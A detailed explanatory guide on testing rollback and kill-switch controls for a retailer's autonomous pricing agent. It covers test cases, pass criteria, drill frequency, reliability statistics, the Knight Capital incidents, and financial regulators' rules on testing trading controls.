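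The read-back check must also be tested. After one rollback, somebody secretly changes ten of the restored prices and runs the check again. If the check still shows that every price matches, none of the earlier results count.

A test environment that is simpler than the real system can hide faults. In an article on software rollbacks, Amazon describes two changes that passed every test and then caused errors in real use. In one case, each service in the test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. In the other, engineers had updated all the test servers at once to save time, with the same effect. Likewise, a retailer that tests with 100 products may never fill a queue, and a simulated marketplace that accepts every price can't show what happens when a corrected price is rejected.

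Next, staff test the real agent, which runs every hour on live data but sends its prices to a test price store. They feed it the supplier's file with the kettle's cost at $2.80, wait until it sets a price of $4, and issue the command in the middle of a run, while many other prices are still being sent. The agent runs 168 times a week, so they can try this at many different moments. The people who will be on call at night should issue the command, because the engineers who built it already know which page to open.

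The live trial covers 20 products that the retailer sells on all three channels. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar trial for changes that an agent makes to itself. The trial limits what the agent may do, and somebody decides in advance when it must stop and who has the authority to stop it. The agent must not change during the trial, or staff would be watching a different version from the one that passed the earlier tests.

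The wrong prices in this trial should be ones the retailer is willing to honour, such as $39 for the $40 kettle. These small errors are enough to measure how fast corrections arrive, but testing how the marketplace reacts to a large price change requires a listing that nobody can buy.

The launch decision is easier to defend if the retailer wrote down the pass criteria before the first test. A failure on one channel needn't stop the whole launch. If only the marketplace rejects price corrections, the agent can start on the web shop and the shelf labels without access to the marketplace.

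The test should also confirm that there is a saved set of prices to restore. In a demonstration of its release service, AWS deleted a required file to make a software release fail, and the service restored the previous version. AWS warns that if a team turns on automatic rollback for an existing release process, the service can't return to releases made before then. A new price rollback system may likewise have nothing to restore on its first day, so the retailer should save a set of prices with the finished system and restore it once before launch.

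### Ten cases to test

A rollback under calm conditions tests very little. Each case in the table adds one difficulty that could plausibly occur in a real incident.

| Case | How staff create it | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Late write | Hold back 20 of the agent's writes and deliver them two minutes after the command | The price store doesn't check the epoch number at every write |
| Full queue | Put 40,000 ordinary updates in the marketplace queue first | Corrections wait behind old updates, or the command discards stock levels along with prices |
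| Stale cache | Put a $4 kettle in a basket just before the command, then pay | The page or the checkout still uses the old price |
| Marketplace refuses a large price change | Restore $40 on a test listing priced at $400 | The command counts a refused price as restored |
| Command issued twice | Two people issue it a minute apart; later, resend the first command after the agent's release | The second command goes back one set too far, or the resent one stops the agent again |
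| Agent unreachable | Disconnect the agent from the network | The kill switch works only if the agent responds |
| Login system down | Block the ordinary login and permissions services | The emergency login depends on them, or its password has expired |
| A person's correction after approval | Mark the lamp down from $60 to $45 after saving the set | The command erases the markdown without telling anyone |
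| Promotion in progress | Start a $32 offer on the kettle, then restore a set from before the offer | The shop charges $40 for a kettle that it advertises at $32 |
| Restart after rollback | Correct the supplier's file and release the agent | The agent still uses the $2.80 cost from its notes |

Staff should also test some of the cases in combination, and test bundles as well as single products, because Cloudflare's kill switch failed the first time it was used on a particular type of rule.

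To test a refused price, the product must start out overpriced, so that the rollback is a large price cut. METRO's *Price Guard*, a help page for sellers on the wholesaler's marketplace, describes a rule that rejects such cuts. The rule takes the drop in the total of price and shipping, divides it by the old price without shipping, and rejects the offer if the result is more than 50%. In METRO's example, the price falls from 50 to 30 and shipping from 10 to 3. The result is 27/50, or 54%, so the marketplace rejects the offer, although the total has fallen by only 45%.

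Under such a rule, the kettle could go from $4 back to $40, but not from $400 back to $40. If shipping stayed the same, the rule would block a return to $40 from any faulty price above $80. Sellers can't switch the rule off. METRO tells them to delete the offer and create it again at the lower price, so the rollback would have to do the same. The test should check that the new offer has the right stock and description.

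Late writes can also cause trouble on the marketplace's side. According to Walmart's *Pricing and promotions management API (New)*, price updates may arrive in any order, and the one with the latest creation time wins. This protects the seller only if all its programs use the same clock. Walmart's *Update pricing for multiple items in bulk (New)* recommends using UTC, the international reference time, for the date in bulk price files. Suppose the agent's sending program uses UTC, but the rollback program uses New York time. In summer, a correction sent at 14:10 in New York would appear nearly four hours older than the $4 price sent at 14:00, and the marketplace might ignore it.

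When the queue is full, the marketplace can acknowledge a correction before applying it. Amazon's *Listings FAQ* says that a bulk file joins a queue and that the seller receives an error report only after the file is processed. Staff should therefore stop the clock only when the product page shows $40.

The result also depends on when the test begins. Zentail, a company that connects sellers to marketplaces, sends updates to Amazon every 15 minutes, and Amazon then takes one to five minutes to apply them. A correction made at 14:10 could be live at 14:16, while one made at 14:14 may miss the next file and not appear until 14:35. Zentail's help page is several years old, so its times may have changed, but any sender that works in batches has the same pattern. The retailer should test at several points in the 15-minute cycle and plan for the longest time.

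Some marketplaces are much slower. Walmart's *Item management SLA and terminology* allows up to six hours before submitted item data become available. GeekSeller, which sells software to marketplace merchants, writes that price files at Walmart can take several hours or longer. For a marketplace like that, staff should also measure how quickly they can take a product off sale.

Promotions can block a rollback. GeekSeller says that Walmart refuses ordinary price changes that conflict with a current or scheduled promotion until the seller removes or adjusts the promotion. Promotions can also cause an advertised price to differ from the shop's. Google's *How to fix*, a help page for merchants, lists a sale that has just started or ended among the common reasons for this mismatch. At least one test should therefore run while a promotion is ending, and the read-back should include the advertised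 price.

### Pass criteria

The time limits below are each channel's propagation time plus a margin for the command's own work.

| Measure | Required result |
|---|---|
| Read-back after restoring the whole catalogue | All 40,000 products match on all three channels (120,000 prices) |
| Slowest price in the web shop | Right within 2 minutes |
| Slowest price on the marketplace | Right within 20 minutes |
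| Slowest shelf label | Right within 70 minutes |
| Agent writes that the store accepts between the stop and the release | 0 |
| Planted late writes in the store's log of refusals | 20 of 20 |
| Prices that a second, identical command changes | 0 |
| Prices that change outside the chosen scope | 0 |

A 99.9% requirement on the read-back would still allow 120 wrong prices. A kettle left at $4 can sell out while the other 39,999 products are priced correctly. The time limits apply to the slowest price for the same reason.

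The test includes 20 planted writes because the agent might happen to send nothing after the command. Without them, the store could pass by accepting no late writes, even if it couldn't refuse them.

In the test where the marketplace refuses the correction, the command passes if it takes the product off sale and adds it to the list of open problems. In the live trial, the same criteria apply to 60 prices, three for each of the 20 products.

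### Changing the format of the price record

A retailer can pass every test and then break its rollback with the next software release. Amazon reports that the most common reason its engineers couldn't roll back was a change in how programs store or exchange data. The new version writes data that the old version can't read.

Amazon solves this by splitting such a change into two releases. In its example, servers store data in the XML format, and engineers want to switch to JSON. After the first release, Prepare, every server can read both formats but still writes XML. The second, Activate, makes them write JSON. If Activate goes wrong, engineers return to the Prepare version, which can read any JSON the servers have already written.

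They can't roll back any further, because the original version can't read JSON. Amazon therefore waits between the two releases, usually for a few days, until it is confident that it won't need the original again. It also confirms that every server has received Prepare. Knight Capital had no such check when its technician missed one of eight servers.

Suppose the retailer stores the kettle's price as 40, in dollars, and wants to store it as 4000, in cents. The Prepare release updates every program that reads prices, including the rollback and the read-back check, to handle both formats. A version number stored with each price set identifies its format, as Amazon recommends. After the Activate release, the retailer saves new price sets in cents. The table shows the price customers would see after a rollback.

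| Software in use | Restoring a set saved in dollars | Restoring a set saved in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $40 | $4,000 |
| Prepare | $40 | $40 |
| Activate | $40 | $40 |

The original software is no longer safe once a set in cents exists. A test before Activate should restore both kinds of set using the Prepare version, and a test after Activate should restore both using the Activate version.

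Amazon stops reading the old format only after it has rewritten all its stored data in the new one. The retailer can't do that, because approved price sets can't be changed. If it saves one set a night and keeps 60, its programs must be able to read prices in dollars for another 60 days.

Amazon also tests both deploying each change and rolling it back. Engineers update about half the servers in a realistic test environment, so that both versions run together under simulated traffic. They then update the rest, and return all the servers to the old version by the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and scheduled job to run at least once. The retailer saves its approved set every night, so each stage would take a day, and staff should issue the rollback command during each one.

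The article doesn't report how many faults such tests catch, and Amazon cautions that its advice on data formats won't suit every system. But the reasoning is easy to check in the kettle example, and the extra release is little work compared with the harm of listing a catalogue at 100 times the right prices.

Splitting the release doesn't help when the marketplace changes the format it accepts. Amazon stopped supporting price updates sent as XML or flat files and gave developers until March 31, 2025 to move to JSON. A separate rollback program might still send XML, and only a test against the real marketplace would reveal it.

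### Restoring the agent along with the prices

Lonkar writes that rollback should be "a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction to restore a prior prompt". The retailer would keep the agent's earlier settings, the versions of its tools and of the outside services it uses, and the steps for converting data back. If a change has altered the agent's memory, staff restore a saved copy or reverse the conversion. Lonkar's checklist requires them to test all this before deployment, along with any compensating actions. The plan is sensible, but Lonkar hasn't tried the framework on a real agent, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

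The restart test can cover most of a rollback test. Staff save the agent's state at 13:55. At 14:00 the agent reads the faulty file, records that the kettle's cost has fallen, and gives a test customer a refund. Staff restore the prices, correct the file, return the agent to its 13:55 state and release it. The test passes if the next run prices the kettle at $40 and the customer has received exactly one refund.

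A second refund is a realistic danger. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent make a payment and then restored the agent to its earlier state. It repeated the payment every time, whereas an agent that wasn't restored never did. The simulated bank's duplicate check didn't stop the second payment because the agent had created a new reference number for it. The experiment was small, but software developers have reported similar repetitions in several widely used agent tools.

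Traces of the error can remain outside the agent's own records, because servers that run language models store intermediate results from text they have processed to avoid computing them again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which stored results from an abandoned task changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request no longer contained the discarded text. The restart test should use the same model server as the faulty run, because a fresh server in the isolated copy would hide the problem.

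*Always-On Agents* found 27 works with some form of rollback, but none reports how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses, or how much time and computing it takes. The retailer therefore has no published success rate to compare its results with, and has to record these figures itself.

### What a clean record proves

A rollback that fails 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing 30 tests in a row, so 30 successes don't prove that the failure rate is zero.

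If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication. They give it for more than 30 patients. At 30, the formula gives a bound of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

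| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in four real uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 34% |
| 300 | 1% | 4% |

These are the worst rates that fit the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be much lower. But if the retailer needs the rollback four times a year, it could still be quite likely to fail within a year, even after 30 clean tests.

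The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If 300 rollbacks in the isolated copy all use the same price set and an empty queue, and the first one works, the other 299 will almost certainly work too, so they add little evidence. Restoring 40,000 prices at once also doesn't count as 40,000 tests, because an expired marketplace password would make every marketplace price fail together.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined how much confidence a clean record justifies when the tests may not be independent. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants assurance that it fails no more than once in 10,000. If she has some doubt that the tests are independent, her confidence rises at first as the clean record grows but eventually falls, because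 she would also see a very long clean record if the tests were too easy or the checker missed failures. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence her initial beliefs allow, so the fall is a worst case. It is still a good reason to use the next hour for a different test, or for testing the read-back check.

Lonkar's simulations are an extreme example of how a procedure with a clean record can still fail. Lonkar tested a statistical procedure for deciding whether to accept an agent's changes to itself. In each of nine conditions, the procedure accepted no harmful changes in 3,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of trials with a harmful acceptance. When Lonkar calibrated the procedure on unrepresentative data, it accepted at least one harmful change in all 3,000 trials.

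The ten cases in the table don't provide a failure rate either, because staff chose them for their difficulty. According to Salako and Zhao, tests can support an estimate only if each situation is as likely to come up in testing as in real use. Once the rollback has passed the ten cases, the retailer could therefore run 30 more tests, drawing the time of day, scope, type of error and queue length at random. Nobody knows the mix of conditions in real incidents, so the 10% bound would still be rough.

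If one of these rollbacks fails, staff repair the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Zhao describe the same practice for nuclear reactor protection systems, where after a repair, testing resumes with a new sequence of cases.

### A version for a small seller

AWS's guidance on software testing puts the tests that reduce the greatest risks first, and for a retailer with an autonomous pricing agent, rollback tests are surely among them. The same guidance lists automated tests for rarely used functions, which include rollback, as a common mistake because they bring little return. But if the full programme took 30 working days at $400 a day, it would cost $12,000, the same amount the retailer would lose if all 500 kettles sold at $4.

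A seller with 200 products on one marketplace can't justify 30 days of testing. The minimum version takes about an hour, plus the marketplace's own delay:

1. Export the current prices, check them, and save the file under today's date where the repricing tool can't change it.
2. Pause the repricing tool and lower three prices by a dollar by hand.
3. Note the time and upload the saved file.
4. Look at the three product pages on a phone, without logging in, until all of them show the saved prices. Note the time again.
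5. Check the marketplace's error report, switch the repricing tool back on, and look at the pages once more after its next run.

The file may contain more than prices. Mirakl's *OF01*, the upload instructions for a system that runs marketplaces for other companies, lists columns for the discount price, its start and end dates, and the quantity in stock. If the seller exports a file on Monday and uploads it on Friday, the upload may restore Monday's stock levels, and customers could order goods that are out of stock. The seller should update the quantities before uploading.

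Mirakl accepts one such file a minute from each seller and provides a separate error report for every upload. If it detects a duplicate request, it returns the number of the existing upload instead of starting a new one, which is useful when somebody clicks twice. But a seller who practices a second time with the same file should check the product pages, because an upload number doesn't prove that the prices changed.

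The measured time determines what the seller should do first in an emergency. If the prices are back within two minutes, uploading the file is enough. If it takes 20 minutes, the seller should take the mispriced products off sale before uploading anything. One RepricerExpress customer lost $375 a minute, and at that rate a 20-minute wait would cost $7,500.

If the seller has another hour, they can repeat the exercise without pausing the repricing tool. If the tool overwrites the restored prices, the seller will have to cut off its access to the marketplace account before uploading the file, and they should practise that too.

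## How often should the controls be tested after launch, and how can a test avoid doing harm?

The hypothetical retailer should drill its rollback on a few products about once a month, repeat the drill after every change that could affect it, and restore the whole catalogue at least once a year. The reasoning behind these intervals comes from engineers who maintain emergency valves and other rarely used safety equipment, and it needs some adjustment for software. Drills can also cause incidents, so the retailer has to limit the damage they can do.

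### How long a fault stays hidden

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The British safety regulator takes a simple formula from it in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*:

**share of time out of order ≈ λT/2**

Here λ (lambda) is the number of latent faults per year and T is the time between tests in years. Suppose faults arise at a constant rate, and each test finds any fault present, which staff repair at once. The chance of a fault between two tests is about λT. The fault is equally likely to arise at any moment, so on average it arises halfway through the interval and lasts T/2. The expected time out of order between tests is λT × T/2, and dividing by T gives the share of time out of order, λT/2.

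If something breaks the retailer's rollback once every two years on average, λ is 0.5. The last column of the table assumes the retailer also needs the rollback four times a year, at random times.

| Time between drills | Share of time out of order | Days out of order per year | Faults that a real emergency reveals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 91 | 75% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 23 | 37% |
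| One month | 2.1% | 8 | 15% |

The fault rate is invented, because nobody seems to have published one for price rollbacks. The formula also overstates the problem a little when drills are far apart. The exact share is the average, over the whole interval, of the chance that a fault has already arisen, as Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

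With yearly drills this gives 21% instead of 25%. With monthly drills the two results are almost the same.

The last column uses the exact formula with the four emergencies a year in place of λ. This column matters most because drills are meant to find faults before an emergency. HSE's rule of thumb is that the number of emergencies per year, multiplied by the interval between drills in years, should be far below 1. For this retailer, quarterly drills give 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is much too high, and monthly drills give 0.33, which is still not very low. A seller that needs its rollback once in five years would get 0.05 with quarterly drills and could reasonably keep that schedule.

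At this fault rate, about 23 of every 24 monthly drills will find no fault. After a year, a manager looking for savings may well conclude that the drills are a waste of time.

If staff need two weeks to repair each fault, the rollback is out of order for another 0.5 × 2/52 = 1.9% of the time, which nearly doubles the figure for monthly drills. Lundteigen and Rausand leave repair time out of the calculation if the plant is in a safe state during the repair. For the retailer, a safe state means stopping the agent while the rollback is broken, or at least limiting it to small price changes.

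A backup route to the marketplace helps less if the same fault can disable both routes. Suppose a retailer has two routes with the same fault rate and tests both every three months. If their faults were unrelated, both would be out of order at once about 0.5% of the time. If one fault in ten disables both, for instance because the marketplace has suspended the retailer's account, the figure doubles to about 1%, and shared faults account for more than half of that. It is therefore worth looking for anything the two routes have in common before building a third.

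### Faults that a drill cannot find

So far we have assumed that every drill finds every fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, list what this would require: the test has to take place under the same conditions as a real emergency and reveal every hidden fault without causing a new one, and the repair has to leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but realistic enough in some cases.

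If a drill can find only a share c of the faults, the others stay until a more thorough test, which takes place every U years:

**share of time out of order ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λU/2**

Suppose a monthly drill on 20 products can find 80% of the faults that would break the retailer's rollback, and a yearly drill on the whole catalogue finds the rest. The monthly drill would find an expired password or a wrong price format, but not a marketplace limit that applies only above 10,000 updates. Faults that the monthly drill can find would leave the rollback broken 1.7% of the time, and the other faults would add 5%. The total of 6.7% is slightly worse than with a thorough drill every three months.

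Drilling the same 20 products every day would hardly help, because the 5% wouldn't change. If the retailer never ran the full drill, the undetected faults would accumulate, and over the first three years they alone would keep the rollback from working about 15% of the time.

HSE works through the same problem for a shutdown valve, using made-up failure rates totaling 0.016 a year. If the plant tests the valve only when it shuts down every four years, the chance that the valve fails when needed is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect a little over half of the failures, lowers this to 1.5%, and even hourly partial tests couldn't get it below 1.4%.

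Nobody knows what share of rollback faults a price drill catches, so 80% is a guess. The retailer can improve the guess by listing every rollback fault it has found, by any means, and checking how many the monthly drill would have caught.

### Software faults arrive with changes

A constant fault rate is a fair approximation for a valve, which corrodes even if nobody touches it. Software faults, however, mostly come from changes, like the one that broke Knight's Power Peg in 2005, so the risk is concentrated around those changes.

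Suppose the retailer changes the agent, the price record or a channel connection eight times a year, and each change has a 5% chance of breaking the rollback. Those changes cause an average of 0.4 faults a year, and changes on the marketplace's side add another 0.1, for the same total of 0.5. With monthly drills alone, the rollback is out of order 2.1% of the time. If staff also run a drill within a day of each of their own changes, a fault from those changes lasts a day at most, and the rollback is out of order only about 0.5% of the time. This takes 20 drills a year, whereas drills at regular intervals alone would take 47 to achieve the same result.

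Changes also tend to come in bunches. If the retailer does most of its development in October, to be ready for Christmas, and holds its yearly full drill in January, a fault introduced in October will remain through the busiest weeks of the year. Holding the drill in early November instead would cost no more and could catch the fault before those weeks.

Securities supervisors have drawn up a list of changes that call for new tests. It appears in the briefing that ESMA issued in February 2026, and RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reproduces the text. Firms must retest an algorithm after each material change, and ESMA gives examples of what may count as one:

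- a change to how the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity
- use on a new trading venue or a new kind of asset
- new thresholds, alert triggers or kill switch logic
- a new outside provider or data feed
- retraining of a machine-learning component.

The list applies easily to retail, where a new supplier's file is a new data feed and a new marketplace is a new venue. Retailers are most likely to overlook retraining, since a learned model may retrain every night without anyone regarding that as a change. A drill after every retraining would find little, because retraining changes the prices the agent chooses, not how they reach the channels. Retraining can still affect how the agent behaves after its release, so the next monthly drill should include a restart.

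ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The monthly drill gives some protection because it happens whether or not anyone thinks a change is important. It also covers changes that the retailer doesn't hear about, such as a vendor's update to the language model behind the agent.

Some faults happen on a known date. If the password for the backup route expires every 90 days, a calendar reminder a week beforehand takes less effort than a drill and works better.

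### Small drills, full drills and drills at night

Engineers test shutdown valves partially because closing one completely often means stopping the plant. That is expensive, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that the shutdown and restart carry risks of their own. In a partial test, the valve moves perhaps 15% of the way, which is enough to show whether it is stuck without disturbing production.

The retail equivalent is to repeat the pre-launch live trial of 20 products. Each drill can include a different one of the ten harder test cases, such as a late write one month and a failed login system the next.

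A full drill on prices can be less disruptive than closing a valve. Staff approve the current prices as a new set and immediately restore it. All 40,000 products pass through the command, the queues and the read-back check, but no customer sees a different price. This tests whether the system can handle the load and whether every product has an entry. It can't show whether the marketplace would accept a large correction, and the marketplace may skip unchanged prices, so staff should also set a badly wrong price on one test listing and restore it. The retailer has to pause the agent for about 70 minutes while the shelf labels update. It should also check that 40,000 messages won't use up its daily quota at the marketplace, which would block ordinary price changes for the rest of the day.

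Large software companies go further and break parts of their live systems on purpose, a practice called fault injection or chaos engineering. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Google has held company-wide disaster-recovery exercises since 2006, in which staff respond to real or simulated failures such as the loss of a data centre.

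Fault injection suits a company with thousands of interchangeable servers, because losing one should not affect users. The retailer has only one price store and one marketplace account. It could block the agent's connection to the store for ten minutes, or delay one queue, and check whether the kill switch still works. Cutting off the store itself during opening hours would be reckless unless the checkout had already switched to its backup copy in the isolated test environment.

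An announced drill on a Tuesday morning tests the software, but not whether the person on duty at 3:00 a.m. can find the right page. Testing that requires an unannounced drill at night. A colleague changes the price of a hidden test listing from $40 to $4 at 3:00 and sets off the alarm. Suppose the person on call answers at 3:06, finds the emergency login at 3:11, and issues the command at 3:13, and the right price is back at 3:14. With real customers, those 14 minutes would have cost $2,016 at $144 a minute. Eleven of them passed before she logged in, so a louder ringtone and a bookmark for the login page would save more time than faster software.

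The EU's RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for use outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

Teams have to assign night drills from a list of names so that everyone on call gets one. If eight people share on-call duty and a monthly drill goes to whoever is on duty, each person has about a 20% chance of going a year without a drill.

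During unannounced drills, staff may mistake a real alarm for an exercise and go back to sleep. Everyone should therefore treat every alarm as real until the command has run. This is reasonable only if a full response to the drill does no damage, and if the colleague running it stays awake to prevent anything drastic, such as closing the web shop.

There is little evidence on how much drills shorten recovery. No public study appears to compare companies that drill with those that don't, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret because companies that drill probably also have better tools and more staff. The retailer can still compare its own recovery times from one drill to the next. If the sixth drill takes half as long as the first, the staff have learned something, though perhaps only how to handle that particular case.

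### Knight Capital's recovery test of October 2011

Tests can cause incidents. One of Google's exercises became a real outage when engineers couldn't reverse the change they had made for it. A test at Knight Capital caused a more expensive incident ten months before the firm's trading disaster of August 2012. The SEC's order on that disaster, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), briefly describes the earlier incident.

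Knight ran a disaster-recovery test with test data one weekend in October 2011. Afterward, its lead market-making desk, which continuously offered to buy and sell certain shares, mistakenly kept using the test data. When trading began on Monday morning, the desk's system generated automated quotes from that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

The test seems to have gone smoothly, but the return to normal business caused damage because nobody noticed that one system was still using the wrong data. The pricing agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose staff run a drill on Sunday with a supplier's file that gives the kettle's cost as $2.80, and forget to switch the agent back to the real file. On Monday morning the agent publishes a price of $4 for the kettle.

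Labelling the test data guards against this. Every price and cost in the drill carries a test label, and the program that sends prices to the live channels blocks anything with that label. Any figure the agent calculates from labelled data must also carry the label, so that a price based on a test cost is blocked too. It also helps to give the drill's file an expiry time. If the file becomes unreadable at midnight on Sunday, the agent stops with an error on Monday instead of trading on it. Labels can't be used this way for the 20 live products, because their altered prices have to reach customers.

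After a drill, the agent should stay on hold until someone who didn't run it confirms that each system is reading live data, that no test prices remain on any channel, and that the passwords and settings are back as they were. Knight afterwards added a similar step to its recovery checklist, to check the test data.

A checklist depends on people remembering to use it, and the SEC pointed out a broader gap at Knight, which had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. A check that stops an agent from starting when its newest input is more than a day old would catch many test files left over from drills. It would also catch a supplier's feed that had stopped unnoticed, but it would miss a test file created that morning.

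Finally, staff need to agree beforehand on what will end the drill early. For the drill on 20 products, the condition might be any wrong price outside those 20, more than ten orders at a test price, or a marketplace price that is still wrong after 20 minutes. Knight's response included a similar stop condition, which made the system stop quoting after a single trade. If that rule had been in place on the Monday, the loss would presumably have been far smaller.

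Staff need a way to end the drill that doesn't depend on the control they are testing, and they need to have tried it beforehand. If the rollback fails, for example, they could take the 20 products off sale.

The SEC faulted Knight for responding to the loss too narrowly. Knight restricted the system to market hours and made the two changes already mentioned, all of which addressed only that system and that mistake. It didn't consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. The loss in August 2012 was about 60 times as large. More tests like the one in 2011 might not have prevented it, because a recovery test isn't designed to find old code on an order router. But a wider review after the first loss could have revealed that Knight had no control to stop a faulty program's orders from reaching the market.

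### When more drills do more harm than good

If each drill carries some risk, then beyond a certain frequency, further drills must do more harm than good. In an example from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, analysts calculated how often to test the main steam isolation valves at one plant by weighing the benefit of testing against the disturbances caused by errors in the tests. They compared intervals from one week to six months and found that about two months was best, though slightly longer intervals were almost as good.

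The retailer can make the same calculation. Suppose a drill takes $100 of staff time and has a 1% chance of causing an incident that costs $5,000, so its expected cost is $150. If a rollback fails in an emergency, the retailer loses an extra $10,560, as in the case where all 500 kettles sell at $4. As before, faults arise once every two years and emergencies four times a year. The last column shows the total if the drill is run carelessly and has a 10% chance of causing the incident, which raises its expected cost to $600.

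| Time between drills | Yearly cost of drills | Yearly loss from failed rollbacks | Total | Total with careless drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $150 | $3,984 | $4,134 | $4,584 |
| Three months | $600 | $1,942 | $2,542 | $4,342 |
| Two months | $900 | $1,426 | $2,326 | $5,026 |
| One month | $1,800 | $790 | $2,590 | $7,990 |
| One week | $7,800 | $198 | $7,998 | $31,398 |

With careful drills, any interval between one and three months costs about the same, so the exact choice matters little. The minimum falls near two months, as it did for the valves, but this is a coincidence. The last two columns show that the care taken in drills matters more. With careless drills, monthly testing costs more than yearly testing, so a retailer whose drills keep causing trouble should make them safer before making them more frequent.

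A higher loss per failure justifies more frequent drills. If a supplier's file misprices 1,500 products and a failed rollback costs $100,000, monthly drills are clearly better than quarterly ones, even at $600 each.

### Legal duties to test and review

No law on ordinary retail pricing seems to require such drills, but trading firms have had to test and review their controls for years. The rules they follow show what a requirement for regular testing might look like, and how firms can meet the requirement without learning much.

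RTS 6 requires an investment firm to assess its algorithms, governance and continuity arrangements once a year. The risk-management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has that function, and senior management approves it. The firm must remedy any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, the firm runs stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests cover the firm's emergency controls, including its kill switch, and must not affect the live systems.

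A load test at twice the recent peak would be too small for a price rollback. If the agent's busiest run in six months changed 6,000 prices, the test would send 12,000, whereas a full rollback sends 40,000 to each channel. The retailer should test with as many prices as a full rollback would send.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to review how well their controls work at least once a year. According to the SEC, they must follow written procedures and document the review, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

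Knight carried out reviews under this rule, but its staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or merely to confirm that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he didn't notice. The written description of Knight's controls left out the lead market-making desk until July 2012, even though that desk had lost $7.5 million nine months earlier. A retailer's yearly review could fail in the same way if the reviewers ask only whether a rollback exists. It is better to ask for the date of the last drill, the times on each channel, and the faults found.

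FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, reports that some firms fail to document the yearly review. For example, some had no inventory of the systems, controls and thresholds they had reviewed.

In August 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which examined how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with the UK version of RTS 6. The review found that self-assessments had improved since 2018, when the FCA last reviewed them, and that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. However, some firms skipped parts of the rules in their self-assessments, had out-of-date policies, or tested without a written procedure. Some firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few market conditions.

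Some of the practices that the FCA praised would suit a retailer. Several firms tested their algorithms against past periods of market stress, and some promptly added new periods as they occurred. A retailer could save the data from every pricing incident and replay them in its next drill. Some firms also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, which would help a retailer find changes that should have led to a drill but didn't. Firms that used other companies' algorithms, however, relied on the vendor's simulations. Those wouldn't be enough for a retailer that rents its pricing agent, because the vendor can't test the retailer's own route to the marketplace.

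The published findings don't cover kill switches, so they provide no evidence of how well the switches work or how often firms test them. The follow-up was also modest. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to an information request, states that the regulator had asked two of the firms for attestations (formal assurances of progress) and had sent no further data requests since the review.

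The ESMA briefing of February 2026 is more specific about when to test the controls that block faulty orders. According to the copy published by the Dutch regulator AFM, ESMA expects firms to test these controls before using them, after any major change to the algorithm behind them, and after an event that suggests they may not be working as designed. A major change in market conditions can also call for a test. ESMA considers it good practice to test again after every recalibration and to monitor the result. The briefing isn't binding and covers only trading firms.

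The duty to test after an event is the easiest of these for a retailer to adopt, because after every real rollback staff already know which prices were restored late or not at all. They can fix the fault, rerun the same case within a few days, and add it to the monthly rotation.
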